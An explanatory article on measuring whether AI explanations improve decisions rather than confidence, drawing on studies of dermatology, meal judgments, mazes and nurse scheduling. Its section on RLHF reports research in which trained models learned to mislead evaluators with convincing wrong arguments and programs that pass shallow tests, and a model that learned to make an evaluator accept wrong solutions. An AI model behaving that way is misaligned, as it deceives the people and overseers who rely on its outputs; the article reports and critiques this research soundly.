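# How to measure whether an AI explanation improves decisions rather than user confidence

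## What it means for an explanation to improve a decision

AI systems advise people on decisions such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous or how to staff a hospital ward, and many also explain their advice. These explanations range from heatmaps laid over an image to paragraphs written by a language model, and the field that develops them is called explainable AI. Developers usually hope that explanations will help people accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. But an explanation can also make people more confident without changing their decisions. Users may say they like the explanations in either case, so determining whether decisions improved requires a controlled study that scores the decisions themselves.

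### A case from dermatology

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to judge from magnified photographs whether dark spots were melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, or nevi, ordinary moles. The study had three phases. In phase 1, the clinicians worked alone. In phase 2, an AI system showed them its diagnosis. In phase 3, it also explained the diagnosis with a short text naming the features it had detected, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and outlines marking them on the image.

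The AI's diagnosis alone raised the clinicians' mean balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of melanomas and nevi correctly identified) from 66.2% to 72.3%. With the explanation, it reached 73.2%, a further increase that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Yet between phases 2 and 3, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12.25% and their trust in the system by 17.52%, and neither increase is plausibly due to chance.

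An *explanation* is anything shown with an AI's advice to indicate why the AI gave it. In this study it was text and outlines, but it can also be a set of feature weights, some similar past cases or a reasoning trace. The right baseline for measuring the explanation's effect is phase 2, which supplied *prediction-only advice*, the AI's answer without an explanation. A comparison with the unaided clinicians of phase 1 would attribute seven points of accuracy to the explanation, although six of them came from the diagnosis alone.

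*Decision quality* is how good a person's final decisions are, scored against what is true or what happens. *Confidence* is how likely the person thinks it is that her own decision is right. A *trust rating* is her questionnaire answer about how much she trusts the AI. Trust differs from confidence because a clinician who overrules a system she distrusts may be very sure of her own decision. Trust ratings are easy to collect but a poor guide to performance.

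*Reliance* is how often the final decision follows the AI's advice. Researchers can measure it from behaviour, without asking for anyone's opinion. The clinicians' diagnoses matched the AI's on 77.1% of images in phase 2 and 79.5% in phase 3. *Overreliance* is following the advice when it is wrong. When the AI was wrong, the match rate rose from 63% to 67.9%, but the confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so it is unclear whether the explanations made the clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice.

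*Calibration* is how closely people's stated confidence matches the share of their decisions that are right. A clinician who says she is 80% sure of her diagnosis for each of fifty lesions is well calibrated if she gets forty of them right.

All the clinicians in this case went through the phases in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results along with the explanation. The result also does not establish a general rule for dermatology. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 eye-tracking study in which 76 dermatologists judged 16 images, found that detailed explanations of the same general sort added 2.8 points of balanced accuracy to plain AI advice. Gains this small are typical, judging by Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of 27 articles, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*.

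### Nine possible results

Adding an explanation to an AI's advice can raise, lower or not change the quality of a person's decisions, and it can independently raise, lower or not change their confidence. The nine possible combinations mean quite different things for that person.

| | Confidence rises | Confidence stays | Confidence falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision quality rises** | The user decides better and feels it. Good, unless the feeling outruns the gain. | The user decides better without noticing, and may go on double-checking work that no longer needs it. | The user decides better and sees more of the difficulty. She may hesitate too long, or ask for help that she does not need. |
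| **Decision quality stays** | The user is surer for no reason. Harmless if she was too unsure before; dangerous if she now stops checking. | The explanation cost reading time and changed nothing that the study measured. | The user has new doubts but no better answers. Useful if she was overconfident, otherwise a waste of time. |
| **Decision quality falls** | More mistakes and fewer doubts: the worst result. | More mistakes, with no inner warning. | More mistakes, but doubt may prompt a check that catches some of them. |

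The dermatology study belongs in the middle row on the left. So does a visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Its 27 participants answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer, then slipped to 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 at the start, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation. The explanation therefore raised confidence without improving accuracy. The sample is small, but measuring both at every step shows when each changed.

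The same team also found a case where explanations improved decisions. On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, people who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, and people who also saw a rationale written by a language model scored 72.5%. The AI was right on only 60% of the questions, so the group that saw the rationale could not have reached its score just by copying the AI's answers. Each group had only 20 people, so the result should be replicated in a larger study. Still, it shows that explanations can do more than reassure people.

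Explanations do not always change confidence, either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports mean confidence of 5.78 on a seven-point scale without an explanation, and 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation.

Some studies cannot be placed in the table. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news articles, then saw an AI's label with an explanation and could revise their own. Their agreement with the reference labels went from 47% to about 50%, and their mean confidence went from 5.29 to 5.75. Because the AI's label and explanation arrived together, we can't tell which of them made participants more confident, even though the figures resemble the middle-left result.

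### Why unearned confidence does harm

Explanations can do harm even when a clinician makes the same number of mistakes with and without them, because her confidence affects what she does next. In an invented example, she diagnoses 72 of 100 lesions correctly and shows a colleague every lesion she feels unsure about. Without explanations, she shows him 40 lesions, including 18 of her 28 mistakes. With explanations, she is just as accurate but feels unsure about only 20 lesions, which include 10 of her mistakes. If the colleague catches every mistake he sees, 10 wrong diagnoses get through without explanations and 18 get through with them, but a study that scored only her own answers would miss this difference.

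Some evidence links higher confidence to less openness to correction. In the puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues found that when the AI disagreed with a participant, each extra point of confidence the participant had before seeing the AI's answer went with about 42% lower odds of switching to that answer. This analysis was exploratory, and sticking to one's answer is sometimes right. But a person whose confidence has risen for no good reason will be harder for a machine or a colleague to correct.

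People can also check less while their confidence stays the same. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eyes of people who were deciding whether to accept an AI's changes to a shift plan. Explanations changed neither the number of accepted suggestions nor the participants' confidence. But participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan itself, which suggests that reading the explanation had partly replaced checking the plan. This could lead people to miss the AI's mistakes.

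### The same pattern before AI

Decades before anyone tested AI explanations, psychologists found that more information can make people much more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave a real man's case history to 32 judges, eight of them practising clinical psychologists and the rest psychology students. He split the history into four parts, each covering a later period of the man's life, and after each part the judges answered the same 25 questions about the man's personality and behaviour. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20%. After the first part, the judges got 26% of the questions right and thought they had got 33% right. After the last part, they got 28% right and thought they had got 53% right.

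Slovic's experiment with horse-race handicappers, who forecast races from past records, is closer to a business decision. He described it in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a 1973 talk to investment researchers. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes the design more fully. Eight expert handicappers looked through 88 variables from a standard performance chart, such as the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry. Each chose the 5 he would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40. Slovic then gave them real data on 40 past races, with the names removed. They ranked the top five horses in each race four times, once with each set of variables, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100%.

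Average accuracy did not change. *Additional information*, an online teaching text, gives the percentages. The experts picked 17% of the winners whether they had 5, 10 or 40 variables, which was better than chance in a race of ten horses. Their confidence rose from 19% with 5 variables, close to their actual accuracy, to 24% with 10 and over 30% with 40. With more information, three of the eight experts became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. They also became less consistent. In the passages that Big Al (2020) reprints in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, Slovic notes that when the experts judged a race a second time, they changed their rankings more often if they had more information.

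Neither experiment would carry much weight alone, since one had 32 judges and a single case history and the other had eight handicappers, but later work points the same way. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which extra information raised confidence more than accuracy. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) provides an example of the worst cell of the table. Basketball fans who bet real money earned less when they knew the teams' names, but still believed that the names helped them.

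The Center for the Study of Intelligence offers a plausible account of why this happens. Much of the additional material an expert receives either repeats what they have already taken into account or concerns things that do not influence their judgement. It cannot improve the answer, but it makes the answer look well supported. An AI explanation that lists features a dermatologist has already spotted would fit this account. In the skin-lesion study, clinicians' trust had a very weak positive correlation (0.087) with the overlap between the AI's reasons and their own.

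The analogy is limited because Oskamp and Slovic supplied more facts about a case, whereas an explanation supplies reasons for somebody else's answer, and good reasons may expose a bad answer. According to the CIA text, extra information also sometimes improves accuracy, and contradictory information can lower confidence. Still, the old experiments establish that a person's growing certainty is not evidence that her judgement has improved, even when she is an expert.

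### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers often test explanations without looking at decisions. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted tests of explanations into three levels, and most of the field still uses its names for those levels.

*Application-grounded* evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a shortened or partial version of the task, so the dermatology study qualifies even though its clinicians saw photographs rather than patients. They recommend comparing the results with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task.

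*Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with lay people, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than doctors. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, or predict the AI's output from the input and the explanation. These experiments suit general questions, such as which explanations people can follow under severe time pressure. But predicting the AI's output is a *proxy task*, a substitute for the real decision. A person may correctly predict that the system will classify a lesion as a melanoma without knowing whether it is one.

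*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher picks a formal property that stands in for clarity, such as how few features a model uses, and shows that a new method scores well on it. This is reasonable when earlier human experiments have validated the property, or when the method is too immature to test on people. It cannot show that explanations improve decisions, because no one uses them to make a decision.

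Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but could confirm a human study in only 128 (0.7%). That figure is probably too low, because they examined only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts used phrases like "user experiment". They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five had tested with users. Perhaps more worrying, many of the studies in the 128 papers asked little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", which measures opinion rather than decision quality.

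### The steps of a study

A study that can separate better decisions from greater confidence goes through these steps, in roughly this order:

1. Choose the decision, the people who will make it and the truth that will score it. Settle how often the AI's advice will be wrong.
2. Work out how much room for improvement there is, given what people already achieve with the AI's answer alone.
3. Assign participants at random to prediction-only advice or to advice with an explanation. Add a group without AI if the value of the advice itself is in question.
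4. Fix the rule for scoring final decisions or forecasts.
5. Decide how participants will state their confidence in each decision, preferably as a probability, so that it can stand beside the share they get right.
6. Plan to record reliance separately for right and wrong advice.
7. Calculate how many participants and cases it takes to detect the smallest improvement worth having, and write down the analysis before collecting data.
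8. Run the study, and compare the explanation group with the prediction-only group on decision quality first, then on calibration and reliance.

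## Why ratings of trust and understanding cannot stand in for performance

Scoring decisions against the correct answers is slow, and for some decisions the correct answer isn't known until months later. Many researchers therefore use quicker measures, asking people to rate how much they trust or understand the AI, or setting a proxy task, usually predicting the AI's answer. To stand in for decision performance, these measures should rank explanations in the same order as people's actual decisions do, but experiments that compared them have found that they may not.

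### An experiment with plates of food

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested both shortcuts on the same 24 photographs of meals. The question for each meal was whether fat made up at least a given percentage of its nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly for 18 of the 24 meals and explained its answers in two ways. An *example-based* explanation showed four other meals the AI treated as similar. A *rule-based* explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Either kind could reveal the AI's mistakes. In one case the AI mistook churros for sweet potato fries, and in another its ingredient list named avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

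In the first experiment, 183 people did a proxy task. They saw each meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and guessed the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people did the real task and judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its answers, and 65 saw its answers with explanations. In both experiments, everyone who saw explanations saw one kind for half of the meals and the other kind for the rest.

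| | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Would rather use this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Guessed the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| **Real task** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

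People who guessed the AI's answers, a proxy task, trusted it more with example-based explanations, while people who made the decisions themselves trusted it more with rule-based ones. A design team that ran only the proxy task would have picked the explanations that users of the real system trusted less. Accuracy on the proxy task was the same for both kinds, so it would not have helped the team choose.

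Ratings from the real task were misleading in a different way. Participants trusted the AI more when it gave rule-based explanations, although it was right equally often with both kinds of explanation, and they were 15 points worse at rejecting its wrong answers. Overall scores differed by only about 1.5 points, because the AI was wrong on just a quarter of the meals and participants did slightly better with rule-based explanations on the rest.

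Explanations raised accuracy overall. Participants who saw them were right 74% of the time, against 68% for those who saw only the AI's prediction and 46% for those without AI. A participant who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 75%. The prediction-only group had just 19 people, and the statistical test treated each person's answers as independent. Trust was also higher with explanations than without them (3.56 against 3.17). The ratings therefore matched performance on whether to explain, but not on which explanation was better at exposing errors.

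Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Their AI was a simulation from 2020 with very short explanations, so the percentages are a poor guide to the long rationales that language models now write. But the experiment shows that people can prefer the explanation that helps them less, so anyone who wants to use ratings instead of scored decisions has to first show that the two agree for that task.

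### Why the choice of task matters

Buçinca and colleagues think that mental effort explains the reversal. In the proxy task, participants had to study the explanations to guess the AI's answers. They found the rule-based explanations more demanding and may have preferred the easier kind. In the real task, people could skip a tiring explanation and accept the AI's answer, and the researchers suspect that many did this with the ingredient lists. They also suggest that an AI whose explanations took more thought may have seemed more competent. This account is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not ask about effort in the real task.

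Thinking aloud appears to have a similar effect to the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues ran the real task in person with 11 people, mostly graduate students, who said what they were thinking as they worked. Eight of the 11 preferred the example-based explanations, compared with 37% of the online participants. If the true share were 37%, eight or more people out of 11 would prefer them only about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The two groups also differed in education and setting, and either could explain some of the difference. The researchers suggest that talking about the explanations made people study them more closely than they otherwise would. If so, think-aloud sessions are a good way to find out what confuses people, but researchers should not measure preferences or decisions in the same sessions.

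A proxy task, such as guessing what the AI will predict, can also miss a real benefit. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanation, one saw feature weights, and two saw counterfactual explanations, which describe how a house would have to differ for the AI to predict a different price. One counterfactual group saw single values and the other saw ranges. People who saw ranges estimated prices more accurately than people who saw no explanation. But all four groups did equally well when they later guessed what the AI would predict for further houses.

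This comparison is imperfect because participants no longer saw the AI's predictions or explanations in the guessing round. The groups' own price estimates did not differ in that round either, so people may have used the explanations while they had them but learned little that lasted. Still, researchers who had measured only guessing would have concluded that the explanations were useless.

Röber and colleagues also avoided trust questionnaires, which they regard as unreliable and prone to bias. Instead, they let participants choose whether the AI's prediction or their own estimate would count. When participants could see all ten features of the house, those who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than the control group did. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the features. Such choices are better evidence of reliance than a questionnaire, but reliance helps only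 when the advice is good, so the estimates still have to be scored.

### Feeling that one understands

Ratings of understanding have a problem of their own, which psychologists discovered without any AI. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's belief that they can explain how something works in more detail than they really can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* gives an account of their method:

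1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
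5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain something than they had before. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests one likely reason, which is that people may mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce the result. A similar confusion could arise with an AI. A loan officer who knows where to find the feature weights on her screen and which colour means "raises the risk" may rate her understanding highly, even if she can't say when the model is likely to fail.

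Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people without technical training who used AI explanations. They ran a moderated study with 40 participants and an unmoderated one with 107 crowd workers. Participants saw explanations of how much each feature had contributed to individual predictions, and tried to work out from these how the model behaved in general. Their sense of understanding fell once the researchers examined it.

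*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains a thing to them. They assume that if they can follow what they see happening, they also understand the mechanism behind it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people who believe in a source's authority may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one, and it lists AI among the sources that could encourage this.

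Asking people "Do you understand how the AI decides?" straight after an explanation will therefore tend to produce inflated answers. Researchers can reduce the problem by having people explain the AI's behaviour, or answer questions about it, before they rate their own understanding. But if researchers test understanding anyway, the test result is a better measure than the rating.

### Explanations with nothing in them

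Trust can rise even when an explanation conveys no information. Social psychologists had found that people comply with a request more readily if it comes with a justification, even an empty one. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested whether the same holds for software. They had 30 people, in three groups, use a prototype that recommended food. One group got no explanations, one got real ones, and one got *placebic* explanations, which look like reasons but contain none. An invented example is "We recommend this dish because our system selected it for you."

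The placebic explanations led to levels of trust similar to those for real explanations. The groups were too small to establish that the two were equally effective, and Eiband and colleagues say only that placebic explanations "may" have this effect. But if an empty sentence can produce much of the increase in trust, a rise in trust after an explanation is weak evidence that anyone used its content. Researchers who care about trust for its own sake can add a group with placebic explanations to find out how much of the rise depends on the content.

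How an explanation looks can also unfairly lower people's opinion of an AI. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, had people use an image classifier and then judge its accuracy. When its explanations made little sense to a human, participants significantly underestimated its accuracy, even though they had seen how often it was right. People may therefore underrate a good system because its reasons look strange, or overrate a poor one because its reasons look familiar. Buçinca and colleagues cite an extreme case in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful ones revealed it.

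Many psychologists would also point to *fluency*, the ease with which people take something in. Readers may mistake that ease for understanding, or for a sign that the text is true. This would explain why people preferred the less demanding explanations when guessing the AI's answers, but not why they preferred the more demanding ones when making real decisions. Fluency probably contributes to how people rate the polished paragraphs that language models write, but the experiments here were not designed to isolate its effect.

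### Welcome explanations that changed little

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) shows how far professionals' opinions and behaviour can diverge. The study included 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. Each participant reviewed six suggested changes to a shift plan with explanations and six without. The explanations were brief, for example that a change would reduce overstaffing.

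In interviews and think-aloud comments, most participants liked the explanations. Eleven called them meaningful and useful, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Yet acceptance and confidence hardly changed (participants accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without), and participants spent less of their viewing time on the shift plan (a median of 63.5% with explanations and 71.2% without). The researchers suspect that the explanations reassured people much as placebic ones do.

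A study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate change in acceptance. No one scored whether the suggestions were good, so we can't tell from the study whether decisions got better or worse. Participants were also thinking aloud, which may have made them pay more attention to the explanations than they would on a busy ward.

Even staff opinions depended on how the researchers asked for them. Staff spoke favourably in interviews, but questionnaires on trust, user experience and explanation quality showed no significant difference between the two versions. Someone citing the study could therefore truthfully report either that staff valued the explanations or that the explanations made no significant difference to trust.

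### When approval becomes the training target

In the cases so far, developers did not build their explanations to win high ratings. But many language models learn partly from human approval, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and further training adjusts the language model to score highly with the reward model. If people approve of convincing mistakes, this process can teach the model to make its mistakes more convincing.

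Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with human evaluators. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The argument is an explanation in the sense used here. In the other task, the model wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

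The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one based on general chatbot preferences and the other on human judgements of this kind of task. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. They then compared each model before and after training.

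| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval went up in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so a lack of effort does not explain the result. The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. Their arguments contradicted themselves less often and cited more believable invented evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators'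 own tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the training code and found, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that it had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model had not seen the stories at all, so it could not have recognised a right answer. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and training could only make it more persuasive.

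Chandna and colleagues reran the training for the questions with the general reward. They used a newer model, the full stories and some smaller fixes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human evaluators. The original code had also cut short about a third of the programming prompts, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect in programming.

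Wen's team replied within a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories. They also say they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long document. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned this choice and presented its training as standard practice.

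The critics have the stronger case that the training was not typical, so the figures in the table do not show the effect of RLHF in general. But the evaluators did make mistakes, and the defence about unchecked documents applies to many users. A manager who rates an AI's summary of a 200-page contract without opening the contract gives the developer the same kind of feedback as a reward model that had no access to the story. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that misleading behaviour has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

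*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) suggests that giving an evaluator a few true answers can help keep its approval tied to accuracy. In the paper, a language model was trained using another language model's approval as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the model had learned to make the evaluator accept wrong solutions. Its reasoning became formulaic and disconnected from the problem. When the evaluator had the true answers for 10% of the problems, or even 1%, accuracy did not collapse. It is not certain that the same would work with human raters, but it would take little effort to try.

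Anyone who evaluates an explanation should therefore ask how its developers trained or selected it. If they kept whichever version got the most thumbs-up, a high approval rating mostly shows that the selection worked and is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is good.

### What ratings are good for

Rating scales are still useful. In *Metrics for explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman and colleagues proposed measures that cover users' satisfaction, trust and sense of understanding. The argument for such scales is that these things matter in their own right and decision scores do not capture them. Buçinca and colleagues accept this, and recommend that ratings "complement rather than replace performance measures".

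Adoption is the clearest example. A hospital about to buy a scheduling system needs to know whether ward managers will use it, since advice is useless if nobody reads it. Asking them is a sensible start, though their later use of the system is better evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* cites a deployment among 156 nurses in which those who engaged more with the explanations were also more satisfied. This finding is useful, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the satisfaction or improved the schedules.

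Ratings are also the right outcome to measure for usability questions, such as whether a text is too long or a screen too crowded. If two explanations lead to equally good decisions, the one people find more pleasant is the better choice.

Open questions and short comprehension tests are often better than rating scales at finding design faults. The nurse-scheduling system also forecast how many staff a ward would need, with a shaded band around the line showing the uncertainty of each forecast. A wider band meant more uncertainty, but many participants picked the day when the band was highest as the most uncertain. An explanatory note did not correct this misreading. The questionnaires showed no significant difference between the versions with and without the band, but 23 of the 44 comments about the band were negative and five were positive. The interviews also showed that a few participants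 had never noticed the explanations of the AI's advice, which a trust score would not have revealed.

Ratings should not be used to judge whether an explanation improves decisions, or to choose between explanations meant to expose errors. Rewording the question does not solve this problem. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants directly which version of the AI had been more helpful, and 68% chose the one with rule-based explanations, even though participants had caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with that version.

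## Choosing the task, the participants and the AI's error rate

A study that scores decisions needs cases with known answers, people to decide them, and an AI that is sometimes wrong. The choice of each can change the measured effect of an explanation, and some choices can reverse it.

### A task with a right answer

Puzzles and exam questions are the simplest tasks, because nobody disputes their answers. They are cheap and need no experts, but they are far from most people's work. Past cases, such as skin lesions that a laboratory has since examined, are closer. Researchers have to hide the outcomes from participants and, if the AI is a language model, make sure that the outcomes were not in its training data. Live forecasts avoid both problems, but researchers cannot score them until the events happen.

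Researchers need to take more care when scoring decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical loan applicants with identical files. The AI calls both unlikely to default, but one does. A loan officer who accepted the advice both times would score one right and one wrong, although she had no way to tell the applicants apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge her by whether she relied on the AI when she could expect it to outperform her. Researchers can still score outcomes, but they need many cases, and preferably forecasts stated as probabilities.

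Some tasks, such as deciding whether an online comment is toxic, have no agreed answer. If qualified people who label the cases independently often disagree with the reference answers, the task may be one of these.

The number of possible answers also affects how well a task measures overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) avoided yes-or-no questions because someone guessing at random would agree with a wrong AI half the time, which would look like overreliance. They used mazes with four possible exits, which lowers that rate to 25%. But with four options, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one, so researchers should record both whether participants rejected the AI's answer and whether their own was correct.

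### Whether people can check the AI's answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they make the AI's answer easier to verify. Suppose an AI answers that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. She can then accept the good answers quickly and save her effort for the bad ones. Together they may do better than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

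Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they allow such a check. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI says where Albert Einstein was born and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm, so a reader can check the answer. In another, an AI wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, but a reader has to read the whole review to find that out.

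Feature weights show what influenced the AI, which is rarely enough to prove its answer correct. They can expose an obvious mistake, such as a lung-cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But an AI can reach a wrong answer for a believable reason, and a person who spots a bad reason may reject an answer that is correct anyway.

Fok and Weld listed 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies and judged whether each explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five tests where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also outperformed both.

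This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves after the results were published. Outperforming the AI is also a stricter test than outperforming people who see only its predictions. Fok and Weld count the experiment with plates of food as a failure, although explanations raised accuracy in it.

Their judgment that written rationales for logic questions did not allow verification also looks less certain now. In the law-school experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who read ChatGPT-5's rationales did much better than the AI itself, while people who read rationales that experts had written for an earlier study scored only 55.5%. Whether people can check an answer may depend on how well the explanation is written as well as on the task.

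### What checking costs

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a closely related idea. They assume that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right, and often accept the answer when checking isn't worth the effort. If so, an explanation will reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier.

The five experiments involved 731 people recruited online. In most of them, participants had to find the true exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it suggested. Others also saw its path, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions ("left, up, right, up"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. The easy mazes were 10 squares wide, the medium ones 25 and the hard ones 50.

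| Comparison | Mazes | Overreliance | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path against no explanation | Easy | No clear difference | 0.16 |
| Highlighted path against no explanation | Medium | No clear difference | 0.92 |
| Highlighted path against no explanation | Hard | Lower with the path | 1.74 |
| Highlighted path against written directions | Medium | Lower with the highlighted path | 1.63 |
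| Highlighted path against written directions | Hard | Lower with the highlighted path | 1.63 |
| Bonus of $0.50 against $0.01 per right answer | Hard | Lower with the larger bonus | 0.93 |

The estimates are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points. "No clear difference" in the table means that the 95% interval included zero.

The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but they worked no better than giving no explanation, whatever the size of the maze. The researchers also tried a path that turned blue after going through a wall. Nobody who saw it accepted a wrong answer, though that group had only 15 people. In the last experiment, participants could trade part of their reward for an explanation, and they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for highlighted paths than for written directions.

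These results support the theory except in medium mazes, where the researchers had also expected the highlighted path to help but it did not. Mazes are also unusually favourable to explanations, because walls are easy to see and the simulated AI's explanations always revealed its mistakes. A doctor who reads a plausible explanation of a wrong diagnosis has no equally obvious sign of the error.

### Problems that participants cannot solve

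In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose exam problems that their participants could follow but not solve, so that they could not check the answers independently and had only the explanation to guide them. The researchers reason that people who can solve a problem may ignore the explanation, in which case comparing explanations measures very little.

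The choice of task partly determines the result. On easy problems, people don't need an explanation, so researchers will probably find no effect. On problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as large mazes, they will probably find a benefit. If people can neither solve the problem nor check the answer, an explanation can only persuade them, unless it contains a flaw, such as a contradiction, that exposes the AI's mistake.

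The split can appear within a single study. In the exam study, participants who said they knew the answer judged the AI more accurately without a reasoning trace (80.0% against 63.6%), while those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged it more accurately with one (58.9% against 46.7%). Participants sorted themselves into these groups, so the difference may have other causes, but a researcher who recruited only the first group could have reached the opposite conclusion about the explanations from one who recruited only the second.

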